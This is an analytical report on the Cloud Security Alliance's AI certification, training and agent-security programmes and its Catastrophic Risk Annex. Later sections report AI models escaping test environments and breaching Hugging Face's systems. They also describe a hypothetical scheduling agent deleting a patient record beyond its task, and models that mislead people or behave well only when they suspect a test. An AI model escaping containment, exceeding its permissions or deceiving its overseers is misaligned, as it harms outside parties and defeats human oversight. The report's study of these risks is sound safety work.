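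Level 2 for AI is weaker than the cloud scheme's Level 2 in one important way. In the cloud scheme, an independent assessor checks the provider against CSA's own controls. For AI, human auditors check the company against ISO 42001, and only a language model reviews its answers about the AICM. The X-ray company could therefore reach Level 2 without anyone from outside checking its signing keys. An ISO auditor might check them, but the designation doesn't guarantee it.

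In June 2025, CSA introduced Valid-AI-ted, which uses a language model to grade the written answers in cloud assessments. The model works from CSA's guidance for auditors and for companies implementing controls. Reavis placed the tool "somewhere in that middle ground" between a self-assessment and a really good, experienced auditor, and he wanted to keep people involved. He said he was surprised by how good the first versions were. They could flag a poor explanation of encryption key management and suggest what to do about it. Google had already put its cloud entry through the tool.

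Valid-AI-ted is useful because many self-assessments are probably vague, and a hospital would rather read a good explanation than a bare "yes". But it grades what a company writes and can't verify whether the company does it. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says the AI version's badge shows that a self-assessment met its benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity". A good writer, or someone using a chatbot that writes well, could improve completeness and clarity without changing the company's security.

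The rules on resubmission make this worse. In the cloud version, each company privately receives a score for every question, after which non-members can fix their answers and resubmit up to ten times, and CSA members as often as they like (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Some companies will use the scores to improve their security and others will reword their answers until they pass, but the badge doesn't show which did which. CSA doesn't seem to have published a comparison of the tool's grades with those of human auditors, which would be the obvious way to test how well it handles the middle ground. In March 2026 CSA nevertheless called the tool an "AI-driven audit engine".

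### Who has signed up

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced in October that Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk had posted their ISO 42001 certificates in the registry by the time the scheme opened. Microsoft and Zendesk became the first two companies at Level 2 on 20 November. Om_Vaiti (2025) called Microsoft's award "a major milestone in responsible AI" that day in *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001*, on the company's blog for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Andesite AI became the third on 28 January 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification*.

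Three companies in ten weeks is a slow start compared with the pledge's hundred signatures in a month, though an ISO certificate takes far more work than a signature. CSA does not seem to publish a total for its AI entries. The "over 3,400 assessments" on its STAR for AI page refers to the cloud programme.

### Training people, and then agents

CSA also certifies individuals through the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) certificate, which it developed with Northeastern University. It released the study materials, the *TAISE Prep Kit*, on 20 October 2025. The course's ten modules start with an introduction to AI and go on to the design of generative models, ethics, threats, governance, cloud security, data privacy and continuous learning. According to CSA's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate*, the course costs $795, including two attempts at the exam, and the exam is not sold separately.

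The exam has 60 multiple-choice questions, six on each module, and candidates have two hours to get 80% right. Someone could miss all 12 questions on two modules, including the one on AI security and safety, and still become a Trusted AI Safety Expert. There are no prerequisites, and the Cloud Security Alliance lists the level as "Foundational" on the digital badge's page. That seems about right for a broad introduction, and a security manager who has never worked with AI could learn a good deal from it. But the title is a problem because an employer might take the word "Expert" literally.

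TAISE won a 2026 SC Award for best professional certification programme. CSA does not appear to have said how many people have passed.

In March 2026 CSA announced three more TAISE tracks. TAISE CxO is for executives, TAISE Agentic is for security staff who work with AI agents, and TAISE Compass, part of a White House effort on AI education, is for high school students. CSA also announced TAISE-Agent, which would certify AI agents themselves using reinforcement learning (training by reward), tests of their behaviour, and "trust profiles".

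Certifying an agent is very different from certifying a person. A security manager who passes an exam will know roughly the same things a month later, but an agent's owner can change its underlying model, instructions or tools in an afternoon, and any of these changes could affect how it behaves. A useful certificate would have to name the exact version tested and lapse when the owner changes the agent. CSA would also need to know that agents behave the same way outside the test, and running multiple-choice exams has given it no experience of that problem.

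### Reception, and the question of neutrality

Most of the reaction in the security industry has been warm. The AICM won a 2026 CSO Award, which honours security projects for business value and thought leadership. Reavis said he was "incredibly proud", and the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) described the AICM as the first framework built for real-world generative AI risks. The security company Tripwire called it "a quiet revolution for trustworthy AI". Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* also praised it, particularly for building on existing standards, and pointed out that no regulation required companies to use it. These are all judgments of the document itself, and neither review describes the results of a company applying the controls.

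Rival certificates are a practical difficulty for companies because their requirements overlap. AIUC-1 covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents and leaves ordinary IT security to older standards. Bregkou presents it as a complement to the AICM, which is mostly fair, because 97 of the 104 CSA controls missing from AIUC-1 cover areas such as physical security and staffing. HITRUST has its own AI security certification with external assessors, and it requires companies to verify the origin and integrity of AI assets, which is close to what MDS-09 covers. A company selling an AI agent to hospitals might therefore have to prove much the same thing several times. In 2024 Reavis had hoped that one free standard would spare companies this duplication.

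A more serious objection is that CSA certifies companies that fund it or work with it, including Microsoft, one of its launch partners. The registry also displays a "Trusted Cloud Provider" seal, which, according to CSA's *STAR Registry Listing for Zendesk* (2014), shows "a commitment to organizational security". To qualify, a company must be a corporate member, volunteer regularly for CSA and employ someone who holds CSA's cloud security certificate. A customer could easily mistake the seal for a finding about the company's security, when it mostly reflects the company's support for CSA.

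CSA has not answered the objection directly, but some features of its program partly address it. Catteddu describes the AICM as free, vendor-agnostic and based on expert consensus, and anyone can read its controls and object that they are too weak. Accredited outside bodies award the ISO certificates that Level 2 depends on. These are real safeguards, although audited companies usually pay the auditors too.

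The safeguards are weakest where CSA does the grading. It sets the passing score for Valid-AI-ted and keeps failures private, so outsiders can't tell whether a partner has ever failed. There is no sign that CSA favours its members, but it could do more to show that it doesn't, and publishing pass rates for members and non-members would be an easy first step.

There is no public evidence that the AICM or STAR for AI certification leads to fewer incidents. Such evidence would be hard to get so soon, with so few companies at Level 2. Even a lower rate of incidents among certified companies might only mean that careful companies are more likely to apply. The cloud registry would be a better place to look, since it has thousands of assessments going back more than a decade. A researcher could compare providers' breach records before and after they moved from a self-assessment to an audit. Insurers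 that cover cyberattacks may already have the data, and they would have a financial reason to find out whether certification justifies a lower premium.

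## AI agents, automated hacking and catastrophic risk, 2026

In an early 2024 interview, Reavis forecast that security would become "AI versus AI" and that the industry would be unrecognisable within two years. The first forecast has largely come true. The SANS Institute (2026), which trains security staff, lists several milestones in a press release. In June 2025, an autonomous system called XBOW outscored every human on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a site where companies reward people for finding flaws in their software. That August, AI systems in a US government contest found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours. In November, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to run whole attacks against about 30 targets.

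The second forecast was too strong. Many security teams had AI tools by early 2026, but much of their work had changed little since 2024. Resilient Cyber describes organisations that have backlogs of hundreds of thousands of known flaws, fix roughly 10% of them a month and take weeks to install a patch.

In 2025 Reavis wanted companies to keep humans in the loop and security staff to become their company's best AI experts. The advice about expertise is sensible, because other departments will adopt agents whether or not the security team understands them. Keeping humans in the loop is harder when attacks are fast. The security company Sysdig documented one AI-based attack in which the intruder had administrator access within eight minutes. If a hospital needs a person to approve every defensive step, the attack could be over before anyone responds. The hospital can decide in advance which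 accounts an automated system may lock, but then people set the rules without approving each decision.

By April 2026 Reavis was talking about "two exponentials at once", meaning the rapid improvement of the best models and the spread of agents inside companies as employees adopt them on their own. There is decent evidence for both. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, in a test where the previous best model had succeeded twice. Resilient Cyber reports that GitHub, where programmers store code, was on pace for 14 billion saved changes in 2026, up from 1 billion in 2025, mostly because of coding agents.

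Reavis said that CSA's announcements that day would let companies "say yes to agentic AI without losing control of it". Most of what CSA announced was still a plan, and a five-week-old foundation was responsible for carrying it out.

### The CSAI Foundation

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) launched the CSAI Foundation on 23 March 2026 at the RSA Conference. CSA said a dedicated body could do the AI Safety Initiative's work faster and on a larger scale as the risks moved from models alone to groups of agents. It also wanted to go beyond writing best practices and start "operating the trust infrastructure for the agentic economy".

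There was probably a financial reason too. Unlike CSA, the foundation is a charity under US tax law, so philanthropists can fund it much more easily. One philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), supported the launch.

The CSAI Foundation started with six programmes, which cover monitoring of agents in use, best practices, training (including the TAISE certificates), a forum for executives, certification through STAR for AI, and experimental projects. One of the experiments is CSA Pod, a live environment where agents interact and CSA collects data on what they do. In August the foundation added a seventh, the AI Resilience Center of Excellence, with the security company Rubrik.

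Rubrik, Qualys, Zscaler and Coefficient Giving underwrite the foundation, which calls them "Vanguard members". CSA does not seem to have published how much each gives. In StorageNewsletter's *Qualys, Rubrik, and Zscaler Join CSAI Foundation as Vanguard Members* (2026), Reavis says the companies bring "critical expertise". They do, but they also sell products in the areas they are helping with. Rubrik sells data recovery tools and is the lead founding partner of a centre on data protection and recovery. Qualys sells vulnerability management and worked with CSA on a paper about how to run it. Coefficient Giving has no security product to sell, so it is a better funder for work that might embarrass the industry.

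The foundation calls itself both independent and an initiative of CSA. Two CSA executives lead its catastrophic risk project, so it isn't very independent of CSA.

### What "securing the agentic control plane" means

In a computer network, the control plane decides where traffic goes and the data plane carries it. CSA borrowed the term "control plane" for the layers that govern an agent's identity, its permissions, its coordination with other agents, its behavior while running, and the basis for trusting it.

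Suppose a hospital uses an agent to reschedule appointments. The agent needs to read the calendar, move bookings and message patients. A busy IT department gives it a senior administrator's account, because that account can do everything and the agent works the first time. One night the agent finds two patients with the same name and date of birth, concludes that one is a duplicate, and deletes a real person's medical record to tidy up. Nobody attacked the hospital. Each layer of the control plane offers a way to prevent this or limit the damage:

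| Layer | What the hospital should have done |
|---|---|
| Identity | Given the agent its own account, so that the logs show who deleted the record |
| Authorisation | Let that account change appointments but not medical records |
| Orchestration | Made sure that any second agent the first one calls on gets no extra access |
| Runtime behaviour | Checked each action before it happened and stopped the deletion |
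| Trust assurance | Kept evidence of all this that an outsider could check |

Authorisation matters most here, since an agent without permission to delete records can't delete the wrong one. For decades, security specialists have recommended giving every account as little access as possible. That advice is harder to follow with agents because they are more useful with more access, and it isn't always clear beforehand what a task will require. Stephanie Cohen of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, named "over-privileged access" as one of the main problems when she welcomed the foundation's launch.

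Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* describes two specifications that the foundation took over in April. Vanta, a CSA member, contributed Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), which covers the runtime layer. A system that follows AARM intercepts each action before the agent carries it out, reviews the agent's earlier actions, and checks the new one against the hospital's policy and the purpose of the task. It then makes one of five decisions, and its components include services for approving or deferring an action. Afterwards it writes a receipt that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

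AARM would probably catch the deletion, because deleting a medical record has little to do with moving an appointment. It would have more trouble with an agent whose job was to clean up duplicate records, because the deletion would fit the task even if the agent was wrong about which patient was real. Checking the agent's purpose can't prevent that mistake, but requiring a person to approve deletions might.

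The other specification, the Agentic Trust Framework, applies "zero trust" to agents. Under zero trust, a system checks every request, even those from users already inside the network. Josh Woodruff, who founded the consultancy MassiveScale.AI, agreed to transfer the framework and will keep leading its development. Herman Errico will likewise keep leading the development of AARM. CSA called these transfers acquisitions but disclosed no financial terms.

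In April, CSA also gained authority to issue CVE identifiers, the standard public labels that let a hospital, its supplier and a security researcher know they are discussing the same software flaw. In March it had planned a "next-generation" numbering authority for agentic AI. Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* reports that the authority it received initially covers flaws in CSA's own software tools. The wider plan would be worth pursuing. Resilient Cyber cites a projection of about 59,000 new CVEs for 2026, and says the US government's vulnerability database had set aside about 29,000 older ones without scheduling them for analysis.

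### *The AI Vulnerability Storm*

CSA's most widely noticed work of the spring was *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, a briefing for CISOs that it released with SANS and two other groups on 14 April. The briefing was a response to Anthropic's announcement that month of Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Gadi Evron, the lead author, said the team wrote the briefing in three days because CISOs needed it "now, not when it was perfect". More than 60 people contributed and over 250 CISOs reviewed it. Reavis was a contributing author, so it is hard to tell which ideas are his.

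The briefing includes the average time attackers take to exploit a flaw after its disclosure, which SANS puts at less than one day in 2026, down from 2.3 years in 2019. Some versions of the figure give about 20 hours and others about 9 hours, but all rely on the Zero Day Clock, a public tracker.

The difference between 9 and 20 hours matters less than how the average is calculated. If the tracker groups flaws by the year they were disclosed, attackers had had seven years to exploit a flaw from 2019 when the briefing came out, but only about a hundred days to exploit one from January 2026. The data couldn't yet include slow attacks on the 2026 flaws, so that year would look fast even if nothing had changed. The average also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploits. Attackers probably have become much faster, but a hospital should work out which few flaws they are likely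 to use and fix those within hours, rather than conclude that it has nine hours to fix every flaw.

In the briefing, Evron and his co-authors listed 13 risks and 11 priority actions. The first action, for that same week, was for companies to use AI agents to look for flaws in their own code before attackers found them. Mozilla has shown that this can work by using Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Evron and his co-authors also recommended that companies require security staff to use agents, because voluntary programmes hadn't overcome the habits of people who preferred not to. Within 12 months, they wrote, companies should have a permanent team that finds and fixes flaws continuously. They also gave more traditional advice, such as dividing networks into sections so that an intruder in one can't reach the rest, and treated burnout among security staff as an operational risk.

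Resilient Cyber called it "one of the more comprehensive practitioner-oriented publications" on the subject and particularly liked the timetable. The reviewer had a connection to the CSA, having recently spoken at one of its summits. But he noted that, in practice, most organisations were already struggling with the basics before AI sped everything up.

That difficulty is a reason to question the order of the briefing's priorities. A hospital that hasn't installed last year's patches would probably do better to install them than to spend the week having AI agents search its code for flaws. But a patch only helps with a flaw that has already been found and fixed. Attackers with something as capable as Mythos might find flaws that no patch yet covers, and the briefing's advice to look for them first would then matter more.

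### The escapes of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also reached outside systems during tests. CSA and the company that runs the RSA Conference wrote a post-mortem of the Hugging Face incident, according to UNLV's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Frontier AI Leadership* (2026).

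In *Downwind of the Labs*, CSA's chief analyst, Mogull (2026), compared the escapes to industrial accidents. When a cloud provider fails, the failure harms customers who chose that provider and signed a contract with it. Hugging Face had not agreed to bear the risks of OpenAI's tests. It was more like a town next to a chemical plant, and governments regulate chemical plants to protect such towns.

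Mogull thought these were the first meaningful cases of a cyber accident directly hitting an organisation with no relationship to the company that caused it. But there was at least one earlier case, in 2008, when Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan and accidentally took it offline for much of the world. The comparison with a chemical plant still works, and it is a fairly tough one for CSA to publish, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both launch partners of its AI Safety Initiative.

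He extended the argument to every company that gives agents passwords and network access, because their mistakes can also affect outsiders. He advised these companies to isolate agents as if they were hostile, monitor them without relying on the agents' own logs, and have a kill switch that works without the agent's cooperation. This goes further than the usual advice to limit permissions. The advice is good even if agents have no hostile goals, because a confused agent can do the same damage.

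Mogull also predicted that if the incidents continued and the labs couldn't demonstrate control, governments would become more likely to regulate, and would do it clumsily. By October, Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* was describing a "policy and regulatory whirlwind" of lawsuits and investigations. The prediction about regulation looks good so far, but it is too early to judge whether the regulation will be clumsy. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that the story of AI going rogue was self-serving hype and would steer regulators toward the wrong fixes. Mogull's comparison to a chemical plant partly avoids this problem, because a plant's operator is responsible for accidents there, and a lab would likewise be responsible whether or not its AI had gone rogue.

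### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

CSA's most ambitious attempt to show that companies can control such systems is the Catastrophic Risk Annex, a planned extension of the AI Controls Matrix. CSA first named the annex in March, as one of the foundation's experimental projects. It announced the launch on 29 April and again on 5 August (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The foundation dates the kickoff to June. Coefficient Giving is funding the annex.

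The Annex is supposed to cover loss of human oversight, uncontrolled behaviour by AI systems, and other harms that are large and irreversible. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), the post that accompanied the April launch, argues that many existing controls are too abstract to check, too static to capture what a system does while running, and too narrow for failures that spread. It gives four examples of what an auditor could test instead:

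- whether anyone or anything can bypass a required human approval
- whether limits on an agent's actions stop it from escalating to unsafe ones
- whether kill switches and rollback work under pressure
- whether monitoring detects behaviour that nobody expected

The plan has become looser since April, when it had four phases: drafting the controls by September 2026, developing methods for testing them by December, running pilot audits in the first half of 2027, and producing public registry entries and a report by the end of that year. The August announcement has three, in which CSA develops the controls, experts stress-test them, and pilot audits validate them. The CSAI Foundation's *Catastrophic Risk Annex* page now shows drafting continuing into 2027. It still lists December 2027 as the completion date but doesn't mention the registry entries or the report.

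As of early December 2026, CSA does not appear to have published any of the controls or audited anyone against them. The controls seem to be behind the April schedule, but the audits aren't late, since both plans put them in 2027. CSA hasn't named an AI company that has agreed to a pilot audit. That matters because CSA said in March that the Annex was designed for audits of frontier models. A pilot at a bank that uses agents would be much easier to arrange but would reveal much less about catastrophic risk.

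"Organizations need practical frameworks they can implement—not just theoretical discussions," Reavis said in August. A list of controls can arguably provide such a framework for loss of human oversight. For example, an auditor can run a hospital's scheduling agent on test data, have an operator press the kill switch, and time how long the agent takes to stop. The auditor can also check that any agents it had called on stopped, and that the hospital can restore what they changed. If the switch fails, the failure will be evident and the hospital can repair it.

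The summer's incidents also strengthen the case for a checklist. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that the labs' testing failures came from faulty test environments and that security standards several years old would have prevented them. If so, an auditor with a checklist in June could have done much to prevent the failures.

However, stronger containment wouldn't change how a model would behave if it got out. By Mogull's account, OpenAI's models left their test environment and then breached Hugging Face's production systems. A company could pass every containment control and still have a model that would do the same.

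Passing a test is also weaker evidence than failing one. An auditor who gets past a human approval step has shown that the step is inadequate, but a more capable model might get past a step that the auditor couldn't. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control raises the related problem that control can slip away in stages. A model might first withhold information, then mislead people, then act against their intentions. It might also seem normal most of the time, so an audit could easily miss the problem.

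*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) warns that everyday variation in how people work can gradually weaken safeguards, and that a valid response can fail because it comes too late. Suppose a hospital manager must approve each unusual action by an agent. In January she reads every request. By June she has seen thousands, nearly all of them harmless, and approves them without reading. An auditor who checks only whether the hospital requires human approval would miss the problem. The paper recommends analysing the whole system for hazards and tracking whether controls keep working, as well as testing the model.

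CSA could build some of this into the Annex. In its April plan, it called for evidence from logs, incident drills and red teams (people who attack a system to test it), which is much better than asking a company whether it has a policy. An auditor could slip a few obviously bad requests into the manager's queue to see whether she rejects them, then repeat the test without warning six months later. That would make a list of controls useful against complacency, but less useful against a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Nobody has a control for that problem that an ordinary auditor could check.

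CSA also has a gap on robots. Reavis said in 2025 that it had no answer for them yet, and the published plans for the Annex don't mention them. Robots are difficult because stopping one isn't always safe. A hospital that halts its scheduling agent loses some work, but if it cuts the power to a robot that is lifting a patient, the patient could fall.
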